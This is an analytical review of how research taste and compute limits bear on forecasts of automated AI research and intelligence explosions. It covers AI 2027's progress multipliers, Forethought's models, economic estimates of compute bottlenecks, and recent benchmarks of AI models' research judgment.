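# Research taste as a limit on automated AI research and on the speed of an intelligence explosion

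## Why faster coding alone would not speed up AI research in proportion

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing conclusions from the results. Writers on AI forecasting also call it experiment selection. They measure it by progress per experiment, so a researcher with twice a colleague's taste learns as much from one experiment as the colleague learns from two. AI systems have taken over programming faster than any other part of AI research. If they come to write all of a laboratory's code, some other part of the work will limit how fast research moves. Several forecasters think the limit will be the choice of experiments and the computing power to run them.

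Much of the discussion goes back to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding at a leading American company in early 2027, and within about a year AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In a companion document, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they expect AI to advance so quickly after it takes over coding, and why faster coding would account for only a modest part of that speed.

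### The research loop

An AI laboratory improves its software by experimenting repeatedly. Its staff choose an experiment, such as a change to a model's architecture or training data, then code it, run it on the laboratory's chips, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Eight researchers described much the same process to Owen (2024) in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Coming up with hypotheses took them comparatively little time, while coding and debugging took a great deal, even for senior people. They regarded both as essential.

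Chips are the scarce resource in AI research, and hiring faster programmers does not add to a laboratory's experiment compute. Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory has for testing ideas, apart from what it uses to train its main models and serve customers. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture a company that spends most of its computing power on one big training run and divides the rest among many teams. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs, and ideas that succeed are tested at larger scales. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the chips.

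Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the human work into experiment selection, or research taste, and experiment implementation, or coding, running and monitoring the chosen experiment. They expect AI to master implementation first. Laboratories have plenty of code to train on and can check new code by running it, but nobody can quickly check whether an experiment was worth doing. The researchers in Owen's fuller report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), also thought engineering would be easier to automate than idea generation. Kokotajlo and Lifland still give a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding will already match the best human researchers in everything else, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate.

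Their milestone for coding is the superhuman coder, a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't specify the system's research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, guess that the first superhuman coder would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company. *Takeoff Forecast*, published alongside it, puts the coder's taste at the 25th percentile.

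Kokotajlo and Lifland express how much such a system would help as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without. The multiplier covers only software, and they attribute about half of current AI progress to growing training compute, so AI as a whole would speed up by less. (The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group has since renamed the quantity "AI software R&D uplift".) Kokotajlo and Lifland are trying to forecast a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms and data used to build AI, the better AI makes further improvements sooner, and progress accelerates without needing more hardware.

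### From a hundredfold to fivefold

A superhuman coder is by definition 30 times faster than the best engineer. It also comes in many more copies, all as good as the best engineer rather than the average one. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore suppose that coding speeds up about 100 times. They estimate that research as a whole would speed up only 5 times, because experiments would take as long to run as before and people would still have to discuss the results and choose the next step. Most of that fivefold speedup comes from getting more out of the same chips.

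The largest contribution, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from flexible prioritization. A company today spreads its chips over many projects partly because a single team could not keep them all busy. The chips would sit idle, or do something unimportant, while the team wrote its next program. If coding took almost no time, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished, so the company would gain more by concentrating its chips on the best project. Suppose the most valuable team has 20% of the compute. Giving it all the compute might make it only 1.5 times faster today, but 5 times faster if coding took almost no time.

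Teams would also look for smaller experiments that answer the same question, and would shift toward work that needs little compute, such as building scaffolds (the programs around a model that help it carry out long tasks). Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would contribute a further factor of 1.2 to 2. They estimate another factor of 1.2 to 2 from less waste, because the AI coders could hunt for bugs before a run starts and stop the run once the answer is clear, whereas medium-sized experiments at today's companies often run overnight with nobody watching. More complex experiments, which test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations, would contribute an estimated factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiply by an estimated 0.8 to 1 for lack of diversity, because the coders would all be copies of one system with the same blind spots.

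Multiplying the ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this to 5 and called it a guess. They had left out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. They also knew that the same method produced an implausibly high number for their next milestone, which was a reason to doubt the estimate.

Other estimates from the same group also show much larger gains in coding than in research. For the weaker AI agents they expected before full automation, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, given limits on compute. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the group's newer model gives a speed-up of roughly 15 times if coding labor is unlimited and taste stays at today's level. That is three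 times the older figure for a superhuman coder, but the speed-up is still limited because a laboratory that can code anything instantly has the same chips as before and is no better at choosing what to run on them.

### Automating the researchers as well

The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, matches the best human researchers at everything, including taste, again with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a progress multiplier of 25. One of their two preferred derivations starts with a simpler case, in which a digital copy that works 30 times faster replaces each employee. The chips do not get faster, so each copy has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking as the human did. If a thirtyfold cut in compute reduces the pace of research to 22% of what it would otherwise be, the net gain is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. The remaining steps adjust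 that figure for the differences between this workforce and the milestone.

| Step | Multiplier | Running total | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster on the same chips | 7 | 7 | Informal polls, adjusted by judgment |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 | Brainstorming about uses for them |
| All workers as good as the company's best | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | about 52 | Survey of eight laboratory staff |
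| Copies share the same blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | about 26 | Guess |

Having thirty times as many workers speeds up research only threefold because compute for experiments is already the limit by then. The extra workers can put more thought into each experiment's design, argue over what the results mean, and work on subjects such as theory that need few large runs.

The rows below the first depend heavily on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had two polls. The larger, on Twitter with 185 responses, asked only how much ten times more compute would help. They needed estimates of how fast research would go with a tenth as much compute, and these came from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. The median answer was 60% of the current speed, and individual answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they reasoned that researchers at the leading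 companies depend more on compute than these respondents did.

They then extended the 40% from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, but made a small arithmetic error. If each tenfold cut leaves 40% of the pace, a thirtyfold cut leaves 0.4 raised to the power of about 1.48 (log 30 / log 10), or 26%, not the 22% they give. Correcting this raises the gain from 7 to nearly 8, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the 40%. With the poll's median answer of 60%, the same formula gives a gain of 14, and with the lowest answer, 20%, it gives less than 3. Carrying those two gains through the rest of the table would put the final multiplier at about 50 or about 10. Of the two forecasters, Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to around 10 because AI systems do not sleep, while Kokotajlo preferred to leave it.

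Kokotajlo and Lifland's other preferred derivation uses interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked what would happen if 30 copies of every employee each thought 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times faster progress, and Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the center. They doubled it because the question covered all AI progress, not just software, then multiplied by 2.5 because a superhuman AI researcher matches the best employee rather than the typical one, and arrived at an estimate of 24.

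They were surprised that the two derivations gave such close results, 26 and 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both derivations include the same factor of 2.5, which came from eight people.

A third attempt, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland extended their list of factors for the superhuman coder, gave 417. They added, for instance, 2 to 8 times for better taste through quantity of thought and 1.5 to 5 times for better taste through quality. They set the result aside because it felt too high and they trusted the surveys more. That seems fair, but it casts doubt on the 5 for coding, which came from the same kind of multiplication. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that the separate factors estimated by Forethought's interviewees also multiplied to a higher number, about 14, while the interviewees' direct estimates of the whole centered on 5. If the factors for the superhuman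 coder overshoot by the same ratio, its 5.8 falls to about 2.

### The gap between the median researcher and the best

The factor of 2.5 and the next big multiplier are both based on one small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everybody was as good as its best researchers and engineers and one where everybody was at its median. The median answer was that the first version would make progress 6.25 times as fast as the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. The median answer for differences in taste alone was 3.25.

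A real company already employs some of the best people, so raising everyone to their level would close only part of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it would close half of the 6.25-fold gap on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 2.5-fold improvement (the square root of 6.25).

The multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher uses the figure for taste alone, 3.25, instead of 6.25, because engineering is no longer a bottleneck by that stage. This system's lead over the best human researcher is defined as twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. The gap is again a ratio, so doubling it means multiplying by 3.25 twice, which gives about 10. Multiplying that by the earlier 25 gives 250.

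Squaring makes the result very sensitive to eight people's estimates of the taste gap. If they had put it at 2, the same calculation would give 100, and at 5 it would give 625. The calculation also assumes that taste can keep rising well past the best human at the rate seen between the median and the best, which is a separate question from the size of the human gap.

The eight respondents know their companies from the inside, so their answers carry some weight, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very high pay of top researchers as a sign that the gap is real. But the respondents were friends of the forecasters, and they were asked about an imaginary company. Nobody has seen a laboratory staffed only by its best researchers or only by its median ones. Their answers deserve at least as much caution as surveys about tools that staff already use, which can also be unreliable. METR (2026),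 an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that one such survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, its framing and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, a process can never take less time than the parts that are not sped up. Critics have used the law to argue against all large progress multipliers. If a task that AI cannot speed up, perhaps gathering data from people, takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than 10 times faster.

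The limit is tighter still for coding. Thomas Kwa considered a version of it in a 2026 analysis of what Anthropic's growing code output implies about the speed of its research. One reader of the analysis gave the example that if work other than coding previously took half of everyone's time, and nothing can substitute for it, the laboratory's useful output of code can at most double. Another comment in the discussion described how, in practice, people could test more product ideas more quickly once code became easier to produce, but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

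Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the law limits how fast a laboratory can do the same work, whereas better taste would lead it to do different work. They imagine an AI that is far better than any human at choosing experiments but worse than humans at coding them, so implementation still takes half of researchers' time. If the AI only saved time on the other half, it could at most double the speed of research. But if it picks experiments that are each worth ten times as much, progress is ten times faster even with the hours unchanged. In the AXRP interview, Lifland likewise describes taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so that five times better taste gets five times more value out of the same chips.

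This reply is logically sound. It also helps explain how a superhuman coder could beat the limit that a simple count of hours suggests, since several of the factors behind the 5 change which experiments a laboratory runs and how much it learns from each. But the reply holds only if much better experiments are available to choose, and Forethought's interviewees disagreed about that. One thought that many human researchers already choose very well and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an automated laboratory might find the valuable ones more often. Two of the five interviewees put the gain from better-designed experiments at 15% or less, and two put it between 2 and 5 times.

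## Whether limited computing power would hold back automated researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland got their multipliers largely by asking researchers what various kinds of help would be worth. Other forecasters start from how much research effort past software improvements took and ask whether automated researchers could keep up as further improvements get harder to find. Both approaches face the objection that a laboratory might have millions of automated researchers but no more chips than before to run their experiments.

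### Forethought's calculation

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reduce much of the problem to one number, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software that is twice as good lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, the next doubling of software takes less than a doubling of cumulative effort, and because the workforce has already doubled, it arrives sooner than the last one did. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

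In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate how fast an explosion would be. They start from the scenario in Forethought's earlier interviews, in which there are 30 copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast, and hold compute constant from then on. The results depend mainly on four inputs.

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
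|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of researchers, a simple economic model |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past progress in computer vision, adjusted |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years | Comparison with human learning, guesswork |
| Gain in pace from doubling the number of parallel workers | 11% to 52% | 23% | Judgment about duplicated work and the share of progress due to labor |

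Davidson and Houlden's value of r depends heavily on adjustments to the data behind it. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware with easy gains to find, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Cutting any one of these multipliers by a fifth would bring the median below 1.

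Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Those years are measured at the recent rate of overall progress, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software. Software alone would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten. Their distribution for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance of a value above 6 and about a 17% chance of one above 20. The headline results are therefore close to what they would have found if progress had sped up once and then kept a constant pace. They estimated the initial speed-up partly from the interviews and polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their multipliers, so the two forecasts are not independent, though their reasoning differs.

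The simulation doesn't model research taste separately. Davidson and Houlden say that their automated researcher is less capable than the superhuman AI researcher of *AI 2027* and probably closer to the superhuman coder, which they describe as lagging behind on taste. They count later improvements in the AI's intelligence as additional parallel workers. If a gain in capability speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, it counts as one doubling of software.

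The AI Futures Project criticizes converting improvements in taste into an equivalent number of copies. With the median inputs, an improvement that doubled the pace of research would count as about ten times as many copies. The conversion works only if adding enough copies would have the same effect, which may be impossible if compute limits what extra copies can achieve.

### The cap, and what taste does to it

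Davidson and Houlden assume that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Economists have a more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, in which this need not be so:

output = (a C^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Output is the pace of software progress, C is experiment compute, L is research labor, a is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily compute and labor can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the one Davidson and Houlden use. When ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term. If C stays at 1 and a is 0.5, unlimited labor can raise output only to 0.5^(1/ρ). Today's pace is an output of 1, with L also at 1, so this limit is the largest possible speed-up.

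The values of ρ below are illustrative. The last column shows how the cap changes if researchers get three times as much progress from every experiment.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ) | Cap on the speed-up | Cap with three times the taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 12 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 96 |

Much of the disagreement about compute is about whether taste multiplies labor, inside the brackets, or the whole expression, in front of them. With ρ = −0.5 and 900 times as much labor as today (30 copies at 30 times the speed), research goes 3.7 times as fast, close to the cap of 4. If each AI system then becomes ten times better, and that is equivalent to ten times as much labor, the pace rises only to 3.9. If it instead means ten times as much progress from each experiment, the pace rises to 37. Multiplying only the compute term by taste, which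 is closer to how Lifland describes it, gives nearly the same answer, because with this much labor the pace depends almost entirely on the compute term.

Two people can therefore agree on ρ and still expect very different intelligence explosions. The formula doesn't specify how far research taste can improve, or whether it can improve while compute stays fixed.

### How tight the limit is

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect limited compute to hold back automated researchers early on. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they judge a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input to software progress. They doubt that effort is the only input because, among the areas of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at a rate of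 three- to fourfold a year.

They have no estimate from AI research, so they borrow one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of about 6, and they argue that such a cap would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. They also point out that decades of better programming tools have not made science dramatically faster, but concede that AI research could be an exception.

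*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently, which amounts to treating taste as a multiplier on the combined contribution of labor and compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't take an explosion for granted, since their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs past 2100.

Davidson answers the manufacturing comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the cap would be at least 32. Economists typically measure ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates are also usually closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around the input they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI might reorganize a laboratory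 in days. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can respond that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these still take the same share of the laboratory's compute. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That record is a better guide than figures from factories to whether compute would hold back research, although total compute for experiments also grew enormously in that time.

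Davidson's most intuitive argument is that low caps are hard to believe. A cap of 6 would mean that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers, starting today, could never make software improve more than six times as fast as it does now. He finds any cap below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. But he bases this judgment on a list of what abundant labor could do and on conversations with researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland distrusted the multiplier they got from a similar list. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it) will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

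Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then used two methods to examine how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and the two methods gave opposite answers.

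The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input was raw compute. An elasticity above 1 means that limited compute does not cap what extra researchers can add. The estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when the input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

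The results diverge because raw compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while a single frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, since the models grew so quickly. Meanwhile the companies spent a falling share of their money on staff. This suggests that raw compute can replace staff, since the companies bought so much more of it as it got cheaper, but also that they couldn't do without frontier-sized experiments, since they spent a growing share on them even as they got more expensive.

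Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Assuming a fixed ratio also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is doubtful because adding training compute to the regression changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Both regressions also treat all staff as equally good, so they cannot show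 what better taste would do.

Erdil and Barnett give no value for r, but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates how much counting compute as a research input would lower it. Research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, research labor 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, software improved about as fast as labor and compute combined, a return of about 1. In a software intelligence explosion only labor would grow, so the effective return would fall to about a third, well below 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered r by only a quarter to account for the loss of compute growth. Lowering it by two thirds instead would have put their median below 1 as well.

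Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI capability must raise research productivity for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. This lets them avoid choosing a formula for labor and compute, since they think nobody knows the right one. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They assume research effort must triple to sustain that rate of improvement, so the 7 points must make research more than three times as productive, or about 15% per point.

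Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only about 4% per point. The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration is just as uncertain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a 9% gain would then be enough.

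Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They leave modeling research taste to future work. If AI systems' taste improved sharply, research productivity would rise by more per point than it has so far, and an average over the past two years could not be used to predict that increase.

### Limits on working in parallel

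Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory might not be able to use a vast number of automated researchers at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models miss this. They allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. His counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers would double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

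AI research has similar constraints. Some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips allows more runs at once without shortening any of them. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives teams of coordinated AI agents as an example. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off an explosion.

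Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents stop helping. His argument most weakens forecasts that, like Forethought's, represent better AI as more workers. He lists improving research taste as a separate way automation could speed up research. Better taste might also ease the constraint, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer rounds of them to reach the same result.

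### Whether taste itself needs compute

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about the automation of AI research, doubts that research taste can improve very far without more computing power. He agrees that taste multiplies the value of experiments, but he thinks researchers acquire it by observing experiments, their own and other people's. They also lose it, because people forget and because judgment formed on last year's models applies less well to this year's. Researchers therefore need experiments both to produce results and to maintain the taste they use to choose the next experiments.

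Suppose a research team sees E experiments a month, gains s units of taste from each, and loses a fraction δ of its taste every month. Its taste settles at sE/δ. If progress is proportional to taste times the number of experiments, halving the team's compute eventually halves both and cuts progress to a quarter, whereas it would only halve progress if taste were fixed. An intelligence explosion would also raise δ, because faster progress would make old lessons obsolete sooner.

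Sourbut doubts that simply thinking harder about which experiment to run would do much to overcome limited computing power. If a researcher generates many proposals and picks the best, each further improvement takes far more proposals than the last, although building on earlier proposals may work better than starting over. The more promising route is to learn more from each experiment, which means raising s.

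Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a way to do that in a reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment about a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of research taste comes sooner than the last. The comment's main evidence is that the best human researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, with almost the same brains and experience. If such small differences matter so much, human taste is probably far below the limit. This is a reasonable argument that better taste is possible, but it gives little indication of how many experiments an AI would need to see to acquire it.

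Greenblatt proposes training AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of small and large experiments. No human could practice on so many, and each result would clearly show the AI whether its prediction was right. The laboratory could then skip experiments whose results are nearly certain and run those likely to teach it the most. He thinks training very good taste would be somewhat difficult but not especially hard. He estimates a moderate benefit, in which a tenfold improvement in algorithms might be worth about 20 times as much research labor instead of 10 times.

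The proposal only partly answers Sourbut's objection. Every copy of an AI system can learn from every experiment the company has run, while a human researcher follows a small share of them, so s could be much higher, but someone has to run the experiments first. A company's archive would supply many results without using extra compute. However, those results would come from older and often smaller models, so training on them would help only to the extent that their lessons apply to the next models.

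## How well AI systems choose and judge research

Forecasters had to guess how much research taste AI systems have until late 2025, when several groups began trying to measure it. The argument in *AI 2027* depends on how much progress an AI system makes with a given amount of experiment compute, compared with a human researcher. Only one of the tests, TasteVal, measures this directly. The others test whether models can recognize a good proposal, pick a sensible next step or carry a project through to a useful result.

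### Judging proposals

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which research would prove influential. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Each model then compared the papers' core ideas two at a time, without seeing the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

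Mahajan and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking by citation speed, which they treat as a rough minimum for superhuman taste. They are confident that the models fell short of that, but they don't claim that the models were worse than people, because they consider citation speed a flawed measure. Their caution seems right, since citations depend on fame and fashion as well as merit and don't reflect how much compute the research used.

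*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relied on researchers' judgment instead. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other model did clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger on general tests of AI agents.

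Readers objected that neither the researchers nor the models had much time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Unlike the models, the researchers discussed the proposals with each other, and they agreed more often than chance only after discussion and when they felt strongly confident. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

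Some of the gap comes from how the models applied the instructions. The researchers and the models had the same scoring guide, with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Baig and colleagues found that the models still gave this a lot of weight when both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. That is worse than guessing, and it looks more like a misapplied instruction than poor judgment of research.

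A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposed projects. The answer scored as correct is whichever proposal a researcher preferred, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

### Choosing the next step

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using decisions whose outcomes they already knew. They collected 502 points in past runs of AI agents where two directions were open and later work showed which was better. Of these, 112 came from AI research tasks and the rest from software engineering. A model sees the work up to that point and picks a direction. It makes each choice twice, with the order of the options swapped, and must be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

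On average, 14 models chose the better research direction 62.3% of the time when the earlier work already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% of the time when only substantial further work would reveal which direction was better. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made almost no difference. Pan and colleagues describe this as limited taste, but on the hardest decisions even an excellent researcher might have no way to tell which direction is better. They also showed that training can improve this judgment. After they trained a model on the reasoning of another model that had seen the outcomes, the trained model chose better on new tasks and completed more of them.

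Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude with the company's own researchers. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions, from January to March 2026, when a researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time.

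The 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human made a mistake. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming that 20% also holds for Mythos Preview and that every moment resembles one set or the other, Mythos Preview would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers made mistakes over two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence about the models' taste, since both models faced the same moments, but nobody tried out their suggestions.

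### Getting more from the same compute

None of these tests has the model use compute for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models direct real experiments. The authors' organization, P-Zero Research, built eight AI research tasks and kept the details secret so that models could not train on them. It published an example task, not used in the test, in which the researcher must select a tenth of a large pool of web text in nine languages to train a small model to predict text as well as possible.

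The model acts only as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, codes it, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison.

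Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. This measure is very close to what the *AI 2027* argument requires, although it compares the model with the best of a few experts rather than a laboratory's median researcher.

| Model | Compute multiplier (best expert = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
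| GPT-4 | 0.03 | not given |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure. For the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way, and its doubling time has been 14.6 months throughout. Both trends are possible because extra compute usually adds little to the score late in an attempt, so a small lead in quality can be equivalent to many hours. The slower trend is the relevant one for measuring how much better the final product gets.

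The tasks are also easier to judge than much of a laboratory's work. Scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes and involves little random noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the lower figures are biased against the models because the experts had still seen the scoring method. A laboratory also runs many experiments at once, at far larger scales, so the multiplier there could be higher or lower.

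TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, which may be their weakest skill. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. AI research is very different from political science, but if the same pattern holds in that field, TasteVal overstates models' overall research taste.

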